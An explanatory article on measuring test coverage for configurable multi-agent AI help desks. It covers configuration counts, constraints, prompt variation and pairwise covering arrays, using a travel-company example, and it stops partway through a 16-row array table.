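# Test coverage for configurable multi-agent AI deployments

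## What is a configurable multi-agent deployment, and what does test coverage measure?

A configurable multi-agent deployment is a software product in which several AI agents share the work and the company running it can change the models, prompts, tools and division of labour. Because these choices can be combined, one product can exist in thousands of versions, most of which nobody has tested.

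In software engineering, test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary programs, free tools print the figure after every test run. Practitioners agree much less about what to count for agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent's tests suffice, and that practitioners instead make that judgment separately for each project.

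### The parts of an agent system

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, usually by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that searches for flights or issues a refund. The model outputs the tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software, called the harness, makes the call and returns the result. The harness also passes messages, keeps memory and enforces rules, so it can be large. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code.

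For example, a travel company might use such a system to answer its customers. A customer writes that the airline has cancelled Friday's flight and asks for a refund. The harness passes the message to the coordinator, an agent whose role (its job in the system) is to work out what the customer wants and where to send the request. The coordinator delegates the request to a refund specialist, which looks up the booking with one tool and issues the refund with another. If the company has switched on human approval, the harness holds the refund until an employee accepts it. If memory is on, the harness also stores a note for the customer's next visit.

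Delegation means that one agent hands control or a subtask to another. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to do this. In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation and writes the reply. When the specialist serves as a tool, the coordinator calls it much as it would call a search function, then writes the reply itself. A developer can also fix the order in which agents speak, which *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls workflow-based interaction. The customer may never notice which arrangement is used, but each can fail in different places. After a handoff, the specialist's mistakes reach the customer directly, while a coordinator using the specialist as a tool can introduce mistakes into a correct answer.

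### Eight settings and 5,184 configurations

The travel company has eight settings to choose. A configuration is one complete choice, with a value for every setting.

| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator model | models A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Specialist model | models A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Coordinator prompt version | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Tool set | look-up; look-up and booking; look-up, booking and refunds | 3 |
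| Enabled roles | booking; booking and refunds; booking, refunds and complaints | 3 |
| Delegation pattern | handoff; specialist as tool; fixed order | 3 |
| Memory | on, off | 2 |
| Human approval | on, off | 2 |

The number of configurations is 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 5,184.

At two minutes a run, a tester could try one customer request in every configuration in about a week of machine time. Testing a hundred requests, with ten runs each because the agents behave differently from run to run, would take over five million runs, or nearly twenty years if they follow one another. The product also tends to grow, and one more specialist with its own choice of four models would raise the number of configurations to 20,736.

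These settings are all ordinary. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes the model, instructions, tools and permitted handoffs as properties that a developer sets for each agent, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* covers saved conversation history and runs that pause for approval. OpenAI has also released free code for an airline help desk, which any developer may modify and use commercially, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework*. Another OpenAI interface lets developers save an agent's settings, override them for a single session, and change the model partway through a session while keeping the conversation history. A conversation can therefore begin in one configuration and end in another, which a list of 5,184 fixed configurations does not cover.

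One badly chosen configuration value can break a multi-agent system even when every agent does its job. Hui and colleagues give the example of ShortsMaker, an open-source program in which four agents make a short video. Its communication mode did not allow any agent to speak twice in a row, but the last agent, the director, had to produce the video and then speak again to end the run, so the program looped. Hui and colleagues add that developers of such systems tend to write only one or two tests, for the main function.

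Testers faced this growth in possibilities before language-model agents were common. In *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) examined a satellite network that watches shipping. Each added satellite brings its own parameters, so the number of possible tests grows exponentially. The researchers proposed testing small components exhaustively and the assembled network more sparsely. Their methods included covering arrays, which are short lists of configurations that together contain every combination of values for any small group of parameters. They also warned that correct behaviour might not be definable for the network as a whole.

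### What a coverage figure counts

To compute coverage, a tester needs an inventory, the full list of things that the tests are meant to exercise, and a rule for deciding when a test has exercised one of them. The inventory and the rule together make up a coverage criterion. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, give the general formula. Let $O$ be the inventory, $X$ the set of tests, and $W(x,\omega)$ the rule, which is true when test $x$ exercises item $\omega$. Then

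$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,O,W)=\frac{|\{\omega\in O : W(x,\omega)\text{ for at least one }x\in X\}|}{|O|}$$

Coverage is the share of the inventory that at least one test has exercised. Testing the same item again does not raise coverage. A small airline help desk with three agents and two tools has an inventory of 13 agents, tool permissions and handoffs, so tests that exercise ten of them give 77% coverage. When the inventory is empty, Kahani and Bagherzadeh set coverage to 1, or 100%, so that a criterion with nothing to check counts as satisfied. This convention is sensible, but it also gives full coverage to a company that lists no items.

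The oldest inventories are pieces of program code. Suppose the travel company's refund tool contains this Python function, which deducts a cancellation fee unless the ticket is flexible:

```python
def refund(price, fee, flexible):
    amount = price
    if not flexible:
        amount = price - fee
    return amount
```

Statement coverage measures the share of lines that the tests run. A single test, with a 200-euro ticket, a 50-euro fee and no flexibility, runs all five lines and gives 100%. But it doesn't test the jump from the third line straight to the fifth, which happens when the ticket is flexible. Branch coverage counts both branches from the third line, so this test covers only one of two. Adding a test with a flexible ticket brings branch coverage to 100% as well. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in the documentation for the common Python tool Coverage.py, shows this gap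 with a very similar function.

The function still has a bug. For a 30-euro ticket with a 50-euro fee, it returns minus 20, so the company charges the customer for cancelling. The function lacks a line that stops the amount at zero, and coverage does not show this because it measures only existing lines. Coverage can also miss faults in existing code. Ned Batchelder's *Flaws in coverage measurement* gives a function with a two-part condition whose second part would divide by zero. Both of his tests satisfy the first part, so Python never evaluates the second, yet coverage is still 100%.

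The two refund tests have expected answers, 150 and 200 euros. In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether the behaviour seen in a test was acceptable, and here it is a comparison with those amounts. Coverage does not depend on the oracle. If someone deleted the expected answers and kept only the function calls, both coverage figures would stay at 100%, but the tests would detect only crashes.

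Mutation testing measures what the tests can detect. The tester inserts small faults into the program, one at a time, and the mutation score is the share that the tests catch. In the refund function, three such faults could be a plus in place of the minus, a deleted "not", and a last line that returns the price instead of the amount. With the exact answers as oracle, the two tests catch all three but still don't reveal the negative refund. With a looser oracle, which only requires that the refund not exceed the price, they catch only the plus sign, so the score falls to a third while coverage stays the same.

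The gap between running code and catching its faults also appears in real harnesses. Xiong and colleagues examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used agent systems, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output. The coding assistant Kimi Code had the best figures. Its tests ran 93% of those lines and caught 71% of the inserted faults. The averages over all ten systems were 44% and 34%.

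Agents make the oracle harder to write. Huo and colleagues point out that the same request can lead to different, equally acceptable replies, so an exact expected answer often does not exist. The reply is also not always the right thing to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when the test should check whether the database contains a reservation. A stricter check can also be wrong. The same article describes how Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer.

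### Configuration, scenario, path and repetition

A test of the refund function varies only the inputs, while a test of the whole help desk can vary four things. A coverage figure for the help desk means little unless readers know which of the four the inventory lists.

The configuration is the set of values chosen for the eight settings. The scenario is the situation the system must handle, including the customer's request and the state of the surroundings, such as a cancelled flight on a day when the booking database is slow. The path is the sequence of agents that take control and tools they call. A repetition is another run of the same scenario in the same configuration. A tester can choose the configuration, the scenario and the number of runs, but can only set up conditions that make a path likely and then check whether the agents took it.

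Four test plans for the travel company show how far apart the figures can lie:

| Test plan | Configurations | Scenarios | Paths | Runs of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the baggage allowance in every configuration | all 5,184 | one | only those that a simple question sets off | 1 |
| Try every listed scenario in the default configuration | 1 of 5,184 | all | whichever happened to occur | 1 |
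| Add requests until every handoff and tool call in the default configuration has occurred | 1 of 5,184 | as many as that takes | every listed handoff and tool call | 1 |
| Repeat the cancelled-flight request in the default configuration | 1 of 5,184 | one | whichever happened to occur | 1,000 |

With the baggage plan, the company could report 100% coverage of configurations even though no customer in any test had asked for a refund. The plan with every scenario would let it report 100% coverage of scenarios after trying only 0.02% of the configurations. The two measures overlap slightly. The refund specialist exists only where the company has enabled that role, so testing every path in the product would require enabling every role at least once, but all of those tests could still use a single model.

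Repetition differs from the other measures because no complete list of runs exists, so "full" can only mean that the tester made as many runs as planned. Repetition still matters. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If the tester runs each configuration only once, one that fails a quarter of its customers has a 75% chance of passing.

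Combining separate coverage figures into one can hide large gaps. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, counts the share of supported models tested as a separate dimension, because an agent that works with one model may fail badly with another. It then takes the geometric mean of five coverage figures, which is meant to penalise imbalance. A zero on any of them brings the total to zero, but otherwise the penalty is mild. A company that tests one of its four models and scores 100% on everything else gets the fifth root of 0.25, or about 76%, and a reader who sees only that total can't tell that three models were never tested.

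### Why task success does not show what ran

Most published tests of agents report the share of tasks completed. That figure helps buyers compare products, but it does not show which parts of the system ran. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that a multi-agent system can complete a task even if some of its tools and delegation paths have never been used.

Their own attempts to write a test show how easily this happens. They wanted one assistant to hand a user over to a second assistant that specialises in Spanish. Their first request asked, in Spanish, for help translating a paragraph, and the first assistant replied in Spanish itself. Two reworded requests also got an answer but no handoff. Only the fourth, which suggested connecting the user to someone who could help in Spanish, triggered the handoff. A grader who saw only the replies could well have passed the first attempt, even though it never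 tested the Spanish specialist.

The travel company could make the same mistake with human approval. Suppose a tester turns approval on and submits the cancelled-flight request, and the coordinator resolves it by offering a later flight, which the customer accepts. The task has succeeded, and "approval on" now counts as exercised in an inventory of settings. But no agent called the refund tool, so the harness never had to hold a payment for an employee's approval, and a fault in that step would have gone unnoticed.

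To find out what a test exercised, the tester needs a record of the path the system took. Commercial tracing products already log the agents' decisions and tool calls, but Huo and colleagues observe that these logs are usually separate from the test suite. Developers read them when debugging and rarely turn what they find into automated checks.

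## How can roles, tools, models and prompts be listed so that they can be counted?

The travel company's count of 5,184 configurations depends on what somebody chose to list. The table gives the coordinator's prompt three values, uses one model setting for every specialist, and leaves out temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Another tester could list ten settings for the same product, or five. The denominator of any coverage figure for configurations comes from such a list, so the tester must first decide on the settings, their values, and the constraints, which are rules about values that cannot occur together.

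### Feature models

Software engineers faced this problem in product lines, which are families of programs that a company builds from shared parts. Their usual tool is the feature model, a tree in which each feature is mandatory, optional or one of several alternatives. Extra rules link features on different branches, for instance by making one require or exclude another. A program can translate the model into a logical formula and then count the valid configurations, check a proposed one, or find features that no valid configuration can contain.

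For example, if the company's look-up, booking and refund tools could each be on or off, there would be eight tool sets. Look-up is mandatory, since no agent can help without reading the reservation, and that leaves four. If refunds also require booking, because a refund cancels the ticket, the three sets in the company's table remain.

In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) built a feature model of the settings that control how a language model generates text in Hugging Face Transformers, a free library for running open models. The feature model has 96 features and about 9.37 × 10¹² valid configurations, even after they limited the values of some settings. Temperature can be any positive number, so they kept a few values recommended by the documentation and earlier studies, and made each one a feature that is either on or off, such as "temperature 0.7". They fixed other settings,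 such as the maximum length, at a single value. They drew the constraints from the documentation, the source code and trial runs.

They then sampled 254 configurations. Two algorithms designed to include every compatible pair of features produced 77 and 81 of these, and the other 96 were drawn at random. The researchers ran each configuration ten times on 164 programming problems with three models. About 3% of the configurations would not run, although the feature model allowed them, so it was still missing some constraints. If that share is typical, nearly 300 billion of the listed configurations cannot run. Impossible items make coverage look lower than it is, and testers can waste time trying to reach them.

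*GEAR* (Sanwouo, Zine and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature model for agent systems, with 53 features and about 240 million valid configurations, and a tool that turns a chosen configuration into code for any of ten agent frameworks. The tool rejects contradictions, such as a group of agents set to run both in parallel and in a loop. But the paper checks 32 features against the ten frameworks and finds no way to express 49 of the 320 combinations. The tool leaves these features out of the generated program and records the omission in a report. A tester who works only from the specification could therefore count a configuration as tested when it never ran. Reading the settings back from the running system is safer.

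### One constraint and its effect

Suppose the travel company requires human approval wherever agents have write access to its payment account. Only the tool set with refunds has that access, so it can no longer occur with approval off. The other six settings are free to vary, which makes the number of impossible configurations

$$4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 864,$$

and leaves 4,320. The effect on pairs is much smaller. A pair is one value of one setting together with one value of another, and the eight settings have 250 of them. The rule removes one, leaving 249.

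Knowing about that one pair before choosing the tests still helps. Each configuration contains 28 pairs, so a tester who learns too late that a planned configuration is forbidden and deletes it also loses 27 allowed pairs, some of which may appear in no other test.

The count also depends on what "write access" means. The booking tool writes to the reservation system, and if the rule also covered those writes, it would remove 1,728 configurations and two pairs.

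A constraint should go into the list only if the software enforces it. If the approval rule exists only in a policy document and a deployer can still switch approval off, the forbidden configuration is possible and is probably the one most worth testing. Combinations that merely look silly should be counted too. A refund specialist with only the look-up tool can't issue refunds, but it might tell a customer that the money is on its way.

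### Models and tools

"Model A" is too vague to be a value. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models react to altered prompts, reports the dated version of GPT-5 tested and its minimal reasoning setting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5.2 twice among its 15 models, once with a medium reasoning setting. The study used a temperature of zero where possible and kept the providers' defaults for the reasoning models, which offered no temperature control.

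A usable value therefore includes the dated model identifier, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings. Any setting that nobody can choose is recorded as "provider's default". The date also helps if a provider later changes the model without notice. Sampling settings are included because they can change results substantially. Zine and colleagues found that the same 7-billion-parameter model solved 75% to 80% of the programming problems in the configurations with the best trade-offs between energy and accuracy, but none in two others.

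The value listed for a tool should include its permissions and description as well as its name. Two refund tools may share a name, but one without a limit can do much more damage than one with a 100-euro limit. The description matters because the model reads it when deciding whether to call the tool. "Use for cancelled flights" and "use when a customer wants money back" will probably lead to different refunds.

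Some differences between tools may be safe to ignore. Rabanser and colleagues changed the naming conventions and data formats of tool interfaces, and most models did about as well as before. This is a reason to count two versions that differ only in format as one value. It is weak evidence for ignoring a change in permissions or a description with a new purpose, and they note that they tried only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

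### Roles and a varying number of agents

The company's table avoids duplicate entries by giving all specialists the same model. If each of the three specialists could use any of four models, there would be 64 combinations, and three choices of enabled roles would bring the list to 192 entries. But a deployer that enables only booking has no refund or complaints specialist, so only four of its 64 combinations are different. With one, two or three specialists enabled, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 distinct configurations, and the other 108 entries are duplicates.

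*Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale. Its system has nine workflows, 16 tool sets for each of two agents and three output budgets for each of three agents, which makes 62,208 combinations. Many of these give tools to an agent that the chosen workflow does not contain. Blocking them leaves 41,904.

Duplicates inflate the denominator, and they can also cause a test with only the booking role to count as a test of "refund specialist on model C", although no refund specialist existed. The solution is to add the value "not applicable" to the settings of every optional agent and to forbid all other values when that agent is absent.

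If a coordinator can create more agents during a run, the tester can group the number created into bands, such as none, one, and two or more. The tester then has to observe which band occurred, as with a path.

### Three ways to divide up prompts

Prompts are free text, so they have no fixed set of values to list. The company's table lists saved versions instead, each with one exact text. Versions are easy to count and identify exactly which text ran. However, the labels don't show whether versions 1 and 2 differ by a comma or by the entire refund policy, and full coverage of three versions provides no evidence about a fourth.

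A tester can list prompts by the classes of instruction they contain. One setting might be whether the coordinator must offer another flight before a refund, and another might be whether it must ask before acting. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026) describes a working version of this idea for a data-analysis task, in which a feature model selects stored snippets and a program joins them into a prompt.

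*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an existing prompt and then writes tests for them. From a prompt that asks for a word's part of speech, it extracted four rules about the output, including one that the answer must be "Unknown" if no listed tag fits. Such rules can serve as an inventory, but they are one model's interpretation of the prompt. This prompt said to return only the tag, yet models sometimes added an explanation, perhaps because they interpreted "only the tag" as ruling out just the full name of the part of speech. Sharma and colleagues also designed the tool for prompts inside software, where inputs are narrow, so a help desk's prompt would be harder.

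The remaining option is to sample paraphrases. These have no natural denominator, since nobody can list every way to say something. *perturber* (2026) offers a catalogue of 68 named text changes in 11 families, which makes studies comparable, but trying all 68 would not cover every possible wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a model to rewrite 285 prompts and kept 262 after two other models had checked them. It rightly claims only that its result was robust to the rewrites tested, not to arbitrary rewording.

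The kind of instruction seems to matter more than its phrasing. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, on six models. Changing the kind of system prompt shifted the rate of safe tool calls by 29 to 57 percentage points. Naming the forbidden action in the request, rather than only stating the goal, made a significant difference for one model. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), agents told to develop and compare several approaches did 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning, with similar success rates. Repeating the task word for word had almost no effect on cost.

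### How far rewording changes results

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which changes to spacing, separators and the order of options in prompts moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Some of that sensitivity probably came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. For the small model Gemma 2, on one set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 with a rigid scoring method and 0.005 with another language model as the judge.

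Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. A customer with a cancelled flight has only one question, so this figure matters more to the travel company than the average.

Romanou and colleagues found moderate effects in two commercial models from 2025. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst paraphrase lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5. Typos and similar word-level damage lowered them by 6.49 and 9.32 points, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run per question, so it includes some random variation.

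The evidence for agents is less reassuring. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) found that paraphrases and synonyms changed agents' final answers 19.69 percentage points more often than layout changes, reordering and irrelevant additions did. Most of the ten models tested were small, and the gap fell to 11.10 points without the Qwen family. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases, so some answers may have changed because the paraphrase altered the question's meaning. The paper also found that the agent's first action usually stayed the same and its reasoning drifted from the second step on, so a test that checks only the first tool call would miss the drift.

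The study by Rabanser and colleagues is the closest match to the travel company. It included 26 airline customer-service tasks and five paraphrases of each. Sensitivity to wording varied widely between models, and the newest, from mid-2026, were generally only modestly better.

Wording may matter most when the prompt leaves the agent to decide how to behave. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports that in 60% of runs, a Qwen model with an open-ended prompt stated that it needed an instruction. Two rewordings with the same meaning changed that rate to 0% and 100%. Each wording was run only ten times, but a difference between none and ten is unlikely to be due to chance. By contrast, in *KairosAgent* (2026), a forecasting system, rephrasing the rules for using tools changed accuracy by less than two points.

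It therefore makes sense for the travel company to list exact prompt versions as values, use classes of instruction to decide which versions to try, and report paraphrases separately as a sample. Paraphrases should get the most runs where the coordinator has discretion, such as whether to ask before cancelling a ticket.

### Which parts of a prompt do the tests exercise?

A tester can also count each requirement in a prompt as a separate item. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) develops a coverage criterion based on this approach for programs that a language model writes from a description.

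Their method first splits the description into requirements, roughly one per sentence. It then gives a language model the description and one test, asks whether the test follows from the description, and measures how surprising the answer "yes" would be to the model. Next it artificially increases the model's attention to a single requirement, so that this sentence has more influence on the output, and measures the surprise again. If $H$ is the surprise, $T$ the test and $R_i^{+}$ the emphasised requirement, the test covers requirement $i$ when

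$$H(T \mid R_1,\dots,R_i^{+},\dots,R_n) - H(T \mid R_1,\dots,R_n) < \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is zero or slightly below, and the researchers tuned it on a few examples. Emphasising a relevant sentence should make the test less surprising, while emphasising an irrelevant one should distract the model.

One example in the paper is a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and must return −1 if n is larger than m. A faulty program omits the −1 case. Two ordinary tests run every line of this program, so statement coverage is 100%, as it was for the refund function with no check for negative amounts. Prompt coverage marks the −1 requirement as untested.

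In an experiment to see whether this helps, a model wrote more tests for 156 faulty programs whose faults the existing tests had missed. When the model was told which requirements the existing tests had not covered, its tests detected 48.9% of the faults in one benchmark and 57.4% in the other. When it was told which lines of code they had not covered, its tests detected 18.2% and 23.5%. The comparison is not quite clean, because in the second case the model was also given the faulty program and may have copied its mistakes into the expected answers. Some of the gain could also come from giving the model the description rather than from the coverage measure.

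The method has not been shown to work for a help desk. Tambon and colleagues tried it only on short Python exercises, and it needs access to a model's internal attention, which closed commercial models do not provide. More importantly, they tested code that a prompt had produced, whereas the coordinator's prompt guides the agent in each conversation and produces no fixed program to test. A test may match the prompt's sentence about refunds perfectly and still lead to a conversation in which the refund rule never comes up.

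### Systems that choose their own configuration

So far the deployer has chosen the values before a customer writes. In the system by Taparia and colleagues, a small trained controller chooses the workflow, tools, output budgets and prompt fragments for each request. This raised a small Qwen model's success rate on an airline customer-service benchmark from 9% to 18%.

Such a system has no default configuration to test, so the tester must read the configuration from the log. It can change when a customer rephrases a request, because the controller's inputs include the length of the message and a numerical summary of its meaning. A paraphrase test may therefore compare two different teams of agents without the tester noticing.

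The list of 41,904 options is still useful, and it supports two counts. If the harness lets a tester override the controller, the tester can force particular options and count how many have run, though these may include options that customers never meet. The tester can also leave the controller alone and count the options it selects over a large sample of requests. This count reflects actual behaviour, but it can miss rare choices, and retraining the controller can make it out of date.

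### How the list changes the figure

Suppose the travel company has tested only models A and B, for the coordinator and for the specialists, but has otherwise covered every allowed pair. The same tests can produce very different figures:

| What the company lists | Pairs covered | Pairs listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 173 | 249 | 69% |
| Two vendors, where A and C share one vendor and B and D the other | 173 | 173 | 100% |
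| Only models A and B | 173 | 173 | 100% |
| All four models, plus three temperatures of which the tests used one | 193 | 321 | 60% |

The company merged values between the first row and the second. This raised coverage without any new tests, because it removed 76 untested pairs from the denominator. Leaving out models C and D has the same effect, and is honest only if deployers cannot select them. In the last row, a more careful list lowers the figure, so a company that wants a high percentage has a reason not to look for further settings.

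Merging two entries in the list is reasonable when evidence suggests that the difference between them doesn't matter, as with tool interfaces that differ only in format. A shared vendor is a weaker reason to merge two models. When Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with stray characters, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model lost as much as 16 points on average, while the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family lost about 5.

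## How many configurations cover every combination of two or three settings?

Sixteen configurations are enough to include every pair of values the travel company allows. Including every combination of three values takes at least 48. Both numbers are much smaller than 5,184 because a single configuration contains many combinations. A list of configurations that together contain every combination of a chosen size is called a covering array. Testers of ordinary software have built covering arrays since the 1990s.

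### Counting pairs and triples

The easiest way to count the combinations is to add the settings one at a time. A new setting with three values adds three pairs for each value already counted and three triples for each pair already counted.

| Setting added | Its values | All values so far | Pairs so far | Triples so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator model | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist model | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
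| Coordinator prompt | 3 | 11 | 40 | 48 |
| Tool set | 3 | 14 | 73 | 168 |
| Enabled roles | 3 | 17 | 115 | 387 |
| Delegation pattern | 3 | 20 | 166 | 732 |
| Memory | 2 | 22 | 206 | 1,064 |
| Human approval | 2 | 24 | 250 | 1,476 |

The coordinator prompt, for example, adds 3 × 8 = 24 pairs and 3 × 16 = 48 triples. The rule that refund tools require human approval leaves 249 pairs, as before, and 1,457 triples, because the forbidden pair would have formed a triple with each of the 19 values of the other six settings.

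T-way coverage is the share of all allowed combinations of values for t settings that appear in at least one tested configuration. Two-way coverage, also called pairwise coverage, counts pairs of values, and three-way coverage counts triples.

One-way coverage, such as the model coverage in *AgentAssay*, counts only single values. The travel company could reach 100% by running each of its four models once as coordinator and once as specialist, which would test only four of the 16 model pairs.

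### Changing one setting at a time

The default configuration has one value for each of the eight settings, so it contains $\binom{8}{2}=28$ of the 250 pairs, or 11.2%. It also contains 56 triples, or 3.8% of the total.

A common next step is to change one setting, test, put it back and change another. The default uses eight of the 24 values, so trying the other 16 takes 17 configurations, the default and 16 variations. The default covers 28 pairs, and each variation adds seven, one with each setting that stayed the same. The plan covers 28 + 16 × 7 = 140 pairs, or 56% of them, and 392 triples, or 27%.

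Every missing pair consists of two non-default values. If the default uses model A for both the coordinator and the specialist, the plan never tests coordinator B with specialist C, and it covers only seven of the 16 model pairs. If the default has both the refund tools and approval on, the plan also never tests "approval off", because the approval rule forbids switching approval off by itself.

The plan does make failures easy to diagnose, since only one thing has changed. It can also find many faults. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, cite a comparison on five programs with 128 inserted faults. This strategy used fewer tests than pairwise arrays and found as many faults. They suggest that its coverage helps to explain why. With on/off settings, it covers 75% of pairs, however many settings there are. With four values per setting, the share falls to 44%,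 as it does for the company's model pairs.

Random choice does better on coverage. Leaving the approval rule aside, a given model pair has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in a random configuration, so its chance of appearing at least once in 16 random configurations is 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or 64%. Pairs from settings with fewer values are more likely to appear. On average, 16 random configurations cover about 206 of the 250 pairs, or 82%, which is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs. A designed array should therefore be compared with random configurations as well as the default.

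### Nine configurations in place of 81

Four of the company's settings have three values each, which makes 81 configurations if the other four settings stay fixed. There are six ways to choose two of the three-value settings, and each choice has nine pairs of values, for a total of 54 pairs. The nine configurations in the table below cover all 54. The table names each tool set by its most powerful tool and gives the number of enabled roles.

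| Row | Prompt | Tool set | Roles | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | look-up | 1 | handoff |
| 2 | 1 | booking | 2 | fixed order |
| 3 | 1 | refunds | 3 | as tool |
| 4 | 2 | look-up | 2 | as tool |
| 5 | 2 | booking | 3 | handoff |
| 6 | 2 | refunds | 1 | fixed order |
| 7 | 3 | look-up | 3 | fixed order |
| 8 | 3 | booking | 1 | as tool |
| 9 | 3 | refunds | 2 | handoff |

The last two columns are an example. One role occurs with handoff in row 1, with fixed order in row 6 and with "as tool" in row 8. Two roles occur with handoff in row 9, with fixed order in row 2 and with "as tool" in row 4. Three roles occur with handoff in row 5, with fixed order in row 7 and with "as tool" in row 3. Every other pair of columns also covers all its combinations.

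This array's nine rows contain six pairs each, so they cover all 54 pairs without repeating any. General-purpose tools often produce arrays with more rows than necessary. *SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrays that ten methods produce for four settings of three values, which range from nine rows to 13.

### How a greedy method builds an array

One widely used method is IPOG, which Yu Lei and colleagues published in 2007. It is greedy, meaning at each step it makes the choice that covers the most new combinations, without looking ahead.

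For pairs, IPOG starts with two settings and lists every combination of their values. It then adds a third setting as a new column and goes down the rows, giving each row the value that creates the most new pairs. If some pairs are still missing after the last row, it adds rows for them. It repeats this for each remaining setting. For triples, it starts with every combination of values for three settings and counts new triples instead.

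Suppose the method starts with the nine combinations of prompt and tool set, then adds the number of roles. This creates 18 new pairs to cover, nine with the prompt and nine with the tool set. When two values are equally good, the method picks the smaller.

| Row | Prompt | Tool set | Roles chosen | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | look-up | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | booking | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | refunds | 3 | 2 |
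| 4 | 2 | look-up | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | booking | 1 (tied with 3) | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | refunds | 1 (tied with 2 and 3) | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | look-up | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | booking | 1 (tied with 2 and 3) | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | refunds | 2 | 2 |
| 10 (added) | 2 | booking | 3 | 2 |

After nine rows, the three-role setting has not yet occurred with prompt 2 or with the booking tools. A tenth row covers both pairs. It is needed because of how the method broke the tie in row 5. If the method had chosen three roles there, rows 6 and 8 could each have added two new pairs, and nine rows would have been enough. Greedy tools are fast because they never revisit such choices, but this also leads to extra rows.

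The same procedure can handle forbidden combinations by checking, before it gives a row a value, whether the row can still become an allowed configuration. A row with the refund tools can then only get "approval on". The check has to consider all the rules together. If refund tools required approval and approval required memory, then refund tools with memory off would be impossible, even though neither rule mentions that pair. Many older tools apply the rules only afterwards, by deleting forbidden rows. Yang and colleagues note that this can fail on heavily constrained systems.

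Forbidden pairs also make it harder to know how short the array could be. For on/off settings without any rules, an exact formula gives the size of the smallest pairwise array. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which six tests cover every pair of settings for ten switches, which have 1,024 configurations. By the same formula, ten tests are enough for 126 switches. Once some pairs are forbidden, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method finds the smallest array quickly in every case.

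### Sixteen configurations for the travel company

The company has 16 combinations of coordinator model and specialist model, and each configuration contains only one of them, so a pairwise array needs at least 16 configurations. For triples, the two models and the prompt version have 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, so a three-way array needs at least 48. *How Low Can We Go?* (Krupke, Perk and colleagues, 2025) generalises this argument to any set of combinations in which no two can share a configuration. The array needs at least one configuration for each combination in the set.

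For pairs, 16 is also enough. The following array contains all 249 allowed pairs and obeys the approval rule.

| No. | Coordinator | Specialist | Prompt | Tool set | Roles | Delegation | Memory | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | refunds | 2 | handoff | off | on |
| 2 | A | B | 1 | look-up | 3 | as tool | off | off |
| 3 | A | C | 2 | booking | 1 | fixed order | on | on |
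| 4 | A | D | 3 | look-up | 1 | handoff | on | off |
| 5 | B | A | 2 | look-up | 1 | as tool | off | off |
| 6 | B | B | 3 | refunds | 2 | fixed order | on | on |
| 7 | B | C | 1 | booking | 3 | handoff | on | off |
| 8 | B | D | 3 | booking | 2 | as tool | off | off |
| 9 | C | A | 3 | booking | 3 | fixed order | on | off |
| 10 | C | B | 2 | refunds | 2 | handoff | on | on |
| 11 | C | C | 2 | refunds | 1 | as tool | off | on |
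| 12 | C | D | 1 | look-up | 3 | fixed order | off | off |
| 13 | D | A | free | free | free | free | free | free |
| 14 | D | B | 1 | booking | 1 | handoff | off | off |
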